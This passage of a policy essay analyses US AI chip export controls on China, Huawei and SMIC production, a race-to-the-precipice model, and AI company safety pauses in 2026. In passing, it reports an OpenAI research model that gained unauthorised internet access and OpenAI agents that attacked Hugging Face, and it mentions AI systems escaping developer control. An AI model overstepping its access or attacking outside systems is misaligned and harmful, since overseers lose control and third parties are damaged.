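Supporters of the controls reply that China was going to build up its own chip industry anyway. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and added a second round of about 204 billion yuan in 2019. *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan from 2015, aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components and key materials within a decade. Sun himself dates this kind of industrial policy to the early 2000s.

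China's chip technology was also advancing before the October 2022 rule. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's largest contract chipmaker, had already reached the 7-nanometre generation of manufacturing, which TSMC introduced in 2018. Analysts found one of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022.

However, 2022 is a late starting point, because some of what China did before then was a response to earlier US controls. The United States briefly cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020.

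The third round of the national fund, launched in May 2024, was 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two rounds combined. This is consistent with the claim that the controls made chips a higher priority in Beijing, but also with a programme that was growing anyway, since the second round was 47% larger than the first and the third was 69% larger than the second.

The bigger problem with the reply is that Chinese AI chipmakers lacked buyers more than money. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Zero is an exaggeration, but if 95% is roughly right, Chinese AI chips had almost no buyers before the controls, despite years of subsidies. The controls then pushed Chinese customers toward domestic chips. In testimony that Sun quotes,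 Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that the controls had prompted an "accelerated, whole-of-nation effort" to build a nearly complete domestic supply chain.

### Faster than what?

Arguments on this subject often compare China's chip industry now with the same industry in 2022. That shows growth, which nobody disputes. The question is how much sooner, if at all, China will reach independence because of the controls. Independence here means that Chinese factories can supply Chinese AI developers with as much compute, at about the same cost, as they could buy in an open world market. Then

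speed-up = date of independence without the controls − date of independence with them.

A positive number means that the controls help Chinese chipmakers overall, and a negative one means that they hold them back.

The answer also depends on which controls the counterfactual removes. If Washington had restricted only equipment and let Nvidia sell freely, Huawei would have had the same factories and fewer customers. The chip ban by itself therefore almost certainly speeds up indigenization. The equipment controls slow it, at least at first, because they keep the best machines from SMIC. Later they may help Chinese toolmakers as the chip ban helps Huawei, since factories that cannot buy American tools have to try Chinese ones. Chan and Sun give the direction of the combined effect but not its size.

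Huawei's order books are one kind of evidence that could narrow down the controls' effect on China's chip industry, because they would show whether demand or factory capacity limits the company's output. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, another customer raises its profits and gives it more feedback but doesn't increase this year's output. That seems to be the case now. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that its supply could not keep up with demand.

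Comparing companies would also help. BIS put Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes storage chips, on the Entity List in December 2022, but left off ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes working memory, for at least two more years. If the controls were a large help or a large handicap, the two companies' results might have diverged, but both are having a record year (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). This comparison is weak evidence, though, because the companies make different products and a worldwide memory shortage has helped everyone who sells memory.

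The best test of whether the controls help China's chipmakers would be to let Chinese companies buy good American chips again. If Huawei's orders then fell and its customers stopped adapting their software to its chips, the ban must have been driving much of the demand for them. Washington came close to creating such a test in January 2026, when it opened the way for H200 sales, but Beijing blocked the chips.

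### What Chinese factories produce

The market research firm IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025. The figures below come from Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* and The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

| Supplier | Cards shipped in China, 2025 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
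| Nvidia | about 2,200,000 | 55% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% |
| Other Chinese suppliers | about 340,000 | 9% |
| AMD | about 160,000 | 4% |

Chinese suppliers together had 41%, up from at most 5% before the controls if Huang's figure is right. Their share has probably risen since. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, claimed in September 2026, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), that the company's Ascend AI chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though he admitted that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect. Forecasts also show Chinese suppliers gaining share, but the figures are not very consistent. Park's *The Great Decoupling* has Nvidia's share falling from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with IDC's 55% for 2025.

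Market share overstates China's progress in making its own chips. If Washington bans a competitor's chips, Huawei's share rises even if Huawei makes no more chips. Many of the chips counted as Chinese also contain foreign parts. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix and Samsung, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Huawei also had a stock of processor dies (the silicon that does the calculating) TSMC had made for a Chinese intermediary.

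SMIC makes most of the new dies, and its progress has been slow. McGuire says it is stuck at 7 nanometres because of the equipment controls. SMIC lacks ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to make the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, and each pass takes time and can introduce defects. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished product, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*. SMIC's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is also lower than TSMC's. Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes the number, so precise percentages in the press deserve little trust.

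SMIC's capacity is growing quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls this conservative. If all of that went to Ascend, it would yield tens of millions of dies a year. Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. On these figures, SMIC has far more capacity than Huawei needs for its AI chips, although it must also make phone processors and chips for other customers. Smaller designers may struggle more to get manufacturing capacity. Cambricon wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than four times what it shipped in 2025, but Tom's Hardware doubts that it will get the capacity to do so.

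Memory is the tighter limit for Huawei. Downing reports that no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei ships its own brand of it without saying who makes it. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese memory alone, Huawei's compute output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's total output is expected to be nearly 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, so most of this year's production appears to depend on foreign memory, either stockpiled or smuggled. Having more customers will not replenish the stockpiles when they run out.

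Design is moving much faster than manufacturing. Huawei began mass production of its Ascend 950PR in March 2026. By one estimate, the chip is 2.8 times as fast as Nvidia's H20, though the comparison uses 4-bit numbers, which the H20 does not handle natively. It still trails the H200 in speed and memory bandwidth. In September, Huawei moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, according to Peddie. The earlier date will help Huawei's customers less if factories cannot make the chip in quantity.

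Equipment will probably decide how long this lasts. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 critique of the controls, points to Huawei's effort to rebuild the entire chip supply chain inside China. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Volume production would take longer. If the project succeeds, it will be the best evidence yet that the controls sped up China's development of a hard technology, since a factory that could buy from ASML would have had little reason to wait for a Chinese copy.

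### Beijing's refusal of chips it could buy

The United States has twice allowed Nvidia to sell China a chip that Chinese companies wanted, and both times the Chinese government obstructed the sales. The first chip was the H20, in the summer of 2025. Howard Lutnick's remark about addiction led Chinese officials to steer companies away from it, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips, according to Phenomenal World.

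The H200 is the better documented case. Each purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. In July 2026 officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of the chips for training but should use Chinese processors for inference where possible, according to the report in AsiaOne. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each that summer. Tom's Hardware reported that regulators wanted most of each company's allowance to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run the chips.

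Chinese companies badly wanted H200 chips, but their government was keeping them out of the mainland. By early November about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong, with a combined rated performance equal to about two-thirds of all the compute that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The unofficial price of an eight-chip H200 server on the mainland had tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan.

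When Nvidia stopped shipping the licensed chips that month, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to the Reuters text in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Technopolis News reported that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones.

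The split between training and inference looks like ordinary protection of a young industry. China allows imports of some chips that its own companies cannot yet make, while reserving the inference market for those companies. Inference is a good market to reserve because it is large and weaker chips can handle much of it.

Supporters of the controls can fairly say that China is now trying to replace foreign chips with its own, with or without a ban. If Washington allowed more sales, Huawei would still keep much of its protected market. But this doesn't show that Beijing would have acted the same way if the controls had never existed. For seven years after *Made in China 2025*, it let Chinese companies buy as many Nvidia chips as they liked. It began turning the chips away after the United States had cut off supply, changed the rules repeatedly, and said it was selling chips to create dependence.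 Most likely, the controls changed Beijing's policy and loosening them will not reverse it.

That makes the speed-up argument less useful for deciding what to do next, because much of whatever stimulus the controls gave has already happened. Tightening them further would bring Huawei more customers when it cannot supply the ones it has. It would also do little to raise the political priority of building a domestic chip industry, which Beijing already puts ahead of its own companies' need for compute.

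### Why the verdict depends on timelines

In a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Jordan Schneider asked Dario Amodei about Nvidia's objection that selling fewer American chips to China gives Huawei more customers. Amodei replied that he expected China to need 10 to 15 years to catch up, well past the end of the decisive period in 2030. He did not say how much of that progress the controls would cause. He thought the depth of the supply chain and the controls on equipment and repairs would keep Huawei's chips well behind until 2030. Production figures for 2026 support that prediction so far.

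In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, rejects those dates. Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which like electricity change most of the economy, and found that they took decades to spread. Electrification transformed armed forces gradually, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI also needs a decade or more to affect national power, the benefits of controls today shrink and their long-run costs grow. Ding says these costs include China developing its own high-end chips sooner and suppliers reorganizing so that future controls cannot reach them. He notes that the deadline has moved from 2026 or 2027 in Amodei's January 2025 essay to 2028 in Anthropic's May 2026 paper.

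A rough calculation shows how much depends on the dates. It assumes that without controls China would reach independence at the start of 2040, the late end of Amodei's range, and that controls bring this forward by one year (a weak speed-up) or five (a strong one). The decisive period is 2026 to 2030 on a short timeline and 2036 to 2045 on a long one. The table gives the number of years in the decisive period when the United States can still restrict China's compute. The last column is for a policy of selling freely until 2036 and restricting sales after that.

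| Decisive period | Controls now, weak speed-up | Controls now, strong speed-up | No controls until 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short timeline (2026–2030) | 5 of 5 years | 5 of 5 years | 0 of 5 years |
| Long timeline (2036–2045) | 3 of 10 years | 0 of 10 years | 4 of 10 years |

On the short timeline, the speed-up makes no difference. The controls would have to bring China's chip independence forward by more than nine years for it to fall within the period, which is hard to believe of an industry that makes 4% as much compute as Nvidia and depends on foreign memory. On the long timeline, a strong speed-up would mean that the United States had used up its leverage before it needed it.

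If every restricted year is worth the same, controls now are better than waiting when the chance of a short timeline is above 17% with a weak speed-up, or above 44% with a strong one. These thresholds are probably too high, because the last column assumes that China would keep depending on American chips until 2036 if Washington let it, which is doubtful after the H200 episode.

Ding allows that AI could be different if it greatly speeds up its own development. Against that possibility, he cites an experiment in which a small OpenAI team had AI write all its code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the results. His caution was reasonable in May 2026, but it looks weaker after the acceleration that Amodei described in September.

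Ding's history is about when a capability spreads through an economy or an army, rather than when it first exists. The danger that most worries safety supporters, a system that its developers cannot control, depends mainly on when the capability first exists. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did not need decades of adoption first. Ding's evidence therefore weakens the case of a China hawk concerned about the military balance in 2045 more than that of someone who fears an accident in 2029.

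People who support the controls on safety grounds but expect AI to progress slowly have a harder case to make. If the controls help China build a complete chip supply chain of its own by 2035, and dangerous AI systems arrive after that, American rules will not be able to restrict the chips that train China's systems.

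## Whether the leading side would spend its lead on safety

China will probably depend on American chips for some years, so the controls may well preserve an American lead through the period that worries Amodei. But that lead makes people safer only if American developers use it for safety. The third premise of the buying-time argument is that they could slow down without falling behind, and the fourth is that they would. A simple mathematical model of an AI race helps assess the third. The fourth depends on American law and on how companies behave, and the first real evidence about it came in 2026.

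### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

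A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team doesn't mind who wins if its enmity is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*), which is the chance that the leader's AI is safe times the value of a rival's success. Alternatively, the follower can cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, win the race, and expect about *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile if

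*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ ÷ *e*.

The leader can therefore stay in front only if its safety level is at most Δ ÷ *e*, the lead divided by the enmity. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the highest level it can sustain is the smaller of 1 and Δ ÷ *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4. The follower then expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it overtakes, so it gains nothing by reducing safety to overtake. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower would expect 0.3 from waiting and 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake.

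| Lead | Enmity | Leader's highest sustainable safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |

Supporters of chip controls say they lengthen the lead, and critics say they increase enmity. Both could be right, and the ratio accounts for both effects. Safety improves only if the lead grows by a larger percentage than enmity does. In this example, the controls lengthen the lead by half. If enmity also rises by half, to 0.75, the gain vanishes. If it rises to 0.9, the world is more dangerous than it was without the controls. Finding out whether the controls actually increase enmity requires evidence from outside the model.

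The formula includes only the follower's enmity. While the United States leads, the result therefore depends on how much China's leaders and developers would mind an American victory, not on how Americans feel about China.

The follower's initial hostility also matters. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. But even at that level, the leader could keep its safety as high as its lead, because a follower with no precautions left to cut could not overtake it. If the lead was 0.2 and enmity was 0.5 to begin with, controls that doubled the lead could not reduce safety, however angry they made the follower. Someone who thinks Beijing already regards an American victory as a catastrophe should therefore worry less about provoking it than someone who thinks Beijing is still fairly relaxed.

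### More teams, more information, and the model's limits

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random, between 0 and a maximum of µ. When µ is low, a team gains more from cutting corners than from skill. The table applies their formulas with µ and enmity both set to 0.5.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | Chance of disaster, 5 teams |
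| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. The general result supports the argument that chip controls help by leaving fewer developers near the frontier.

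On average, the race is safest when nobody knows who is ahead, because teams that know they are close take more risks. A large lead is an exception. Two teams that know nothing each choose a safety level of µ ÷ 2*e*, where µ is the largest possible lead, while an informed leader with a lead of Δ can sustain Δ ÷ *e*. Openness therefore makes the race safer whenever the lead is more than half of the largest possible lead, so if the United States had a very large lead, it should want Beijing to know.

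The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that the race happens once and that the team with the highest score always wins. Nobody can measure a real lead or enmity in the model's units, either. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits in a footnote and suggest adding uncertain capabilities, different enmities for different pairs of teams, and a race that unfolds over time.

The model also assumes that only the winner builds anything, so the losing team's precautions make no difference. In reality, a developer that is behind can also cause an accident. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind made development less safe. If real developers behave the same way, controls could make American AI safer and Chinese AI more dangerous.

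The model's most serious limit for the buying-time argument is that its leader always wants as much safety as its lead allows, because the only benefit of speed is winning. A real company also earns money from each stronger AI system, even when no rival is close. The model therefore helps in assessing the third premise, but it assumes the fourth.

### The nearest rival may be American

If the two best developers are both American, the leading company can spend only as much time on safety as its lead over the other allows, and chip controls on China don't change that lead.

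The formula extends to this case if enmities can differ. The leader has to stop every rival from overtaking, so its sustainable safety is the lowest ratio of lead to enmity among them. Suppose the leading American company is ahead of its best Chinese rival by 0.2, with enmity of 0.5, and ahead of the next American company by 0.05, with enmity of 0.25. Its lead over the Chinese rival would allow safety of 0.4, but its lead over the American one allows only 0.2. If controls raise the lead over the Chinese rival to 0.3, safety stays at 0.2.

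American companies may mind losing to each other less than Chinese companies mind losing to them, since the winner would be subject to the same courts and government. But the gaps between American companies are also smaller. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November essay in which Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the leader is 3 months ahead of the next American company and 9 months ahead of the best Chinese one, China is the tighter constraint only if the Chinese company minds losing more than three times as much. That is possible, but supporters of the buying-time argument rarely try to show it.

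Danger alone may not be enough to make two firms hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a game in which two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full pause to maximum speed. When the hazard is low, they race. At intermediate levels of hazard, racing and holding back are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Faster progress on safety makes holding back more likely, but the firms may still race even when safety work advances almost as fast as development can.

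The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* illustrate how strong the temptation to develop unsafely can be. Two players who always develop safely earn 59 each. A player who develops unsafely against a safe one earns 121.6 if there is no disaster and nothing if there is, so unsafe development earns more on average unless the chance of disaster is at least 51.5%. If both players develop unsafely, neither gains by switching to safe development alone until that chance exceeds 92.1%, because a lone safe player earns only 5.4. These thresholds depend on payoffs invented for a game, but they show how each company could still be better off racing at a level of risk that would horrify the public.

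Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks people who choose it over competitors to tell those competitors which safety practice attracted them, and he says the competitors then take more interest in that practice. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic committed in September to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in mid-November. However, admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than losing months of a lead, and OpenAI may have had other reasons, including its own accidents.

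Amodei admits that this influence works better when a company leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's method therefore encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he thinks are "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can also set an example from second place, so setting an example is a weak reason to insist on leading.

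### Whether any US law binds every developer

The better reply to the domestic objection is that one government can bind every American company. If Congress made them all meet the same standard before training or releasing a stronger model, none would lose ground to another by complying. The lead over China would then be the one that mattered, and controls that lengthened it would allow more safety. In the example above, such a law alone would raise the leader's sustainable safety from 0.2 to 0.4. If the controls also raised the lead over China to 0.3 without adding to enmity, sustainable safety would reach 0.6.

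The companies can't easily do this by themselves. In his September essay, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. He probably meant antitrust law, under which competitors risk prosecution if they agree to hold back their products.

It appears that no US law in force requires a developer to slow down or gives a safety agency the power to stop a training run. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York has a similar measure, according to Parekh. The California law as signed defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan's December post put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below that figure, so some very capable models may fall outside even these light duties.

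In June, the federal government used export rules to get Anthropic's model switched off overnight, but it never published its reasons, and no company could plan its safety work around such an order. The chief executives of the AI companies have signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It recommends steps such as outside evaluators, but Parekh counts it among the things the industry is doing on its own.

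Amodei's proposed law would be much stronger. A government agency, or testers it licensed, would examine models during training and internal use, and the government could block training runs as well as releases. He had considered limiting the compute that companies may use to improve their models, but now prefers capability thresholds that a model could pass only with matching safety and security. This would suit the buying-time argument well, because a developer would lose only as much time as the safety work took, and all its American competitors would face the same test.

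OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day as Amodei's, 30 November. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with companies raising the limits only as safeguards proved effective. Parekh points out that they proposed no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. In a close race, each company would have to trust the others to observe the limits.

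A binding law is more likely in 2027 than it was in 2026, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill. But a law would need Trump's signature, and he has signed an order to curtail state AI laws. He also appears to want to keep the US lead over China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States leads China and will continue to.

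A longer American lead may not weaken the argument that regulation would let China win, though people who support chip controls for safety reasons expect it to. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, though the moratorium never became law. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, even though American models were ahead at the time, and they could make the same argument with a longer lead.

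Abiri also denies that regulation slows companies down much, and argues that clear rules often help them by reducing uncertainty. If he is right, the leading side needs less of a lead to adopt safety laws than proponents of the buying-time argument suppose. That is plausible for testing and disclosure rules, but not for a rule that stops a training run, since such a rule is meant to cause delay.

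### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI stopped work several times. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. The company described this pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, and said its frontier training now has no live internet access.

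The September pause was a real sacrifice, and OpenAI used it to improve safety. But it is poor evidence for the buying-time argument, because OpenAI was responding to a failure, and most companies stop a machine that has just malfunctioned. OpenAI also wasn't clearly ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that month that Anthropic was winning the race and beating OpenAI "at its own game".

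Anthropic's delay fits the argument better. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay would give the company time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision, and the company would wait longer if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams advancing frontier capabilities to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

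A six-week delay is between 15% and 23% of a six-to-nine-month lead over China, and almost half of a three-month lead over another American company. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for this reason. The setback is probably smaller than these percentages, because the delay covers only pretraining. Anthropic can still improve and sell the models it has, and its researchers can still run experiments.

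One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining its latest models and would be working on later stages of training anyway. The question is fair because Anthropic already had its unreleased November model to work on. Jacob Young replied that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause, and RogerDearnaley pointed out in a separate comment that Anthropic was also moving researchers to safety work, which is a sacrifice. The staff transfer is the more convincing evidence that the pause was real, because those researchers could have done useful work on capabilities whatever stage the next model had reached. The outside evaluators now inside Anthropic could settle much of the question by publishing how the company used its compute during the delay.

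The company has also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on its successors. Training four such models a year would mean eight weeks of waiting in total, during which human researchers and older models would keep working.

RogerDearnaley suspects that Anthropic slowed down at least partly because it was ahead of China. On this reading, American companies have made distillation harder and sped up their own research, and are now less afraid that Chinese developers will catch up. Amodei's claim in November that the United States has room for reasonable precautions supports this reading. But when he explained the delay, he mentioned the gap with China only to show how much is lost by waiting six weeks. Estimates of the American lead had barely moved since the spring, while AI research had accelerated and OpenAI's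 agents had attacked Hugging Face. Fear therefore seems to explain the timing better than the size of the lead does. This fits *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which a greater hazard makes firms more willing to pace development.

The lead may still have made the delay possible. If Chinese models had been level with Claude in November, Anthropic would have found it much harder to explain the delay to investors who had bought its shares less than two weeks earlier. Karpf thinks a company with so much money at stake should not choose its own pace at all. The delay only partly addresses this concern, because Anthropic alone decided when to start it and will decide when to end it.

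Some evidence now supports the fourth premise, but it comes from one company and covers only weeks. That is well short of the six months in Amodei's 2025 example, and further still from the extra year or two he now wants.

### Amodei's condition for a pause

On 6 December Amodei said that the American AI industry should pause only as part of a global pause that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that the pause would also have to be verifiable. A week earlier Amodei had called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The low chance of Chinese agreement is consistent with "infeasible", but "undesirable" is hard to reconcile with saying that the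 world should try.

His condition follows from the size of the lead, since a year-long American pause would more than use it up. The best-known advocate of the buying-time argument therefore does not think the present lead is long enough for a pause, but he does think it is long enough for a slower pace. That claim is a more modest and more defensible version of the third premise.

Amodei considers a global slowdown more realistic than a pause. In his account, democracies would adopt safety rules at home and constrain China with security and export measures, while China would limit its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party's control. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) lists his proposed means as national regulation, chip export controls, limits on distillation, and faster adoption of safeguards by AI companies. It reports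 that this slowdown would, in an optimistic scenario, provide the extra year or two for safety, whereas The Express Tribune attributes that time to a global pause. The difference matters because Amodei thinks a pause is very unlikely.

A slowdown in America might shrink its lead less than expected. *America First*, an essay that calls its own argument speculation, suggests that if American companies released new capabilities more slowly, open models elsewhere would slow down too. It adds that the companies' internal progress need not slow nearly as much. That would protect the lead but weaken the safety case, since a system can escape its developers' control before they release it.

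Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American developers have more room to slow down than Amodei's condition implies. But the United States could lose that room by convincing Beijing that China has to race, so they want Washington to avoid provoking a race and to improve safety, both alone and with others.

Amodei lists four measures. Chip controls and limits on distillation mainly slow China, while regulation and safeguards mainly slow American companies. Washington has moved much faster on the first pair. The chip bills could become law with the defence package within weeks, while the federal law that would make every American developer use the extra time for safety is still an outline in an essay and a bill in preparation.

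## Whether the controls make the rivalry worse

The fifth premise of the buying-time argument is that the gain in safety outweighs any added hostility between the United States and China. Critics reply that the controls harden the rivalry. That charge combines four claims:

- Chinese leaders take the controls as a sign that Washington wants to hold their country down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University and the technology commentator Xiang Ligang have both argued along these lines.
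- The controls provoke retaliation. Cui Fan, a trade economist who advises China's commerce ministry, explains China's rare-earth restrictions of October 2025 this way.
- The controls persuade Beijing that it has to race to the most advanced AI. The closest academic argument comes from Rendall and colleagues, who warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Washington could goad China into a race it has not yet joined.
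- The controls strengthen a story inside the United States that AI is a race the country has to win. Abiri argues that companies and politicians use this story against safety rules.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who co-wrote *Triple Risk*, had already argued in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that racing would make catastrophe and nuclear instability more likely. They also argued that winning would bring less than it seems to, because the winner might not be able to dominate the losers. Both papers criticize racing rather than chip controls. *Triple Risk* mentions the controls only to note that Washington has repeatedly loosened them, which it treats as a sign that the US government has not consistently been racing. Anyone who cites these papers against the controls still has to show that the controls are part of a race, or that Beijing sees them that way.

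Hostility and retaliation are also less important for AI safety than they may seem. A ban on gallium exports is expensive, but it doesn't make an AI system harder to control. The ban matters for safety if it leads either country to develop AI faster or less carefully, or to refuse agreements that would reduce the danger.

### How Beijing sees the controls

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the US rule on remote access "typical economic coercion" on 17 November 2026, the day after the US government issued it. He accused the United States of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

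Officials would probably say this whether or not they felt threatened. Cui gives somewhat better evidence in an essay translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. He thinks Beijing hoped in the early summer of 2025 that Washington would ease its export controls, but became less optimistic between July and August. The timing is odd, because the Trump administration was then reopening sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. But five senators and Representative John Moolenaar were trying to stop those sales, and the administration wanted 15% of the revenue, which Cui describes as an export tax that Chinese buyers would ultimately pay.

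Moolenaar also proposed a "Rolling Technical Threshold" to the Commerce Department. Under it, the United States would sell China only chips slightly better than the best China could make, and would keep China's total computing capacity below 10% of U.S. capacity. Cui concludes that the aim was to keep China dependent, and it is hard to see how else Beijing could have read the proposal. Cui has ties to the Chinese government and is giving his own impression rather than inside information. Still, Beijing next steered companies away from Nvidia's chips, which fits his account.

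Amodei's September 2026 essay is a useful test of whether a safety argument makes the controls look less hostile, because it is about as sympathetic a case as Beijing is likely to hear from an American supporter. Amodei called for tighter chip controls as part of a plan to slow AI down for everyone's sake, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. Asked about the essay two days later, Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together, according to the Associated Press report *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026). An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

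The official reply was milder than some press coverage suggested. Stan reported that the commerce ministry had called the essay proof of American "technological hegemony". But the ministry used that phrase three days before the essay appeared. It was responding on 9 September to American accusations about distillation, according to the state agency Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

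The substance of the Chinese criticism should worry safety supporters more than its tone. In the Global Times, Xiang said that Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, suggested a commercial motive, since a company can expect a higher valuation and fewer competitors if people believe its technology will decide the future of civilisation. Xiao thought Anthropic wanted protection from Chinese open-source models. These are views selected by a state newspaper, not a survey of Chinese experts, but none of the three accepted safety as the main reason for the controls.

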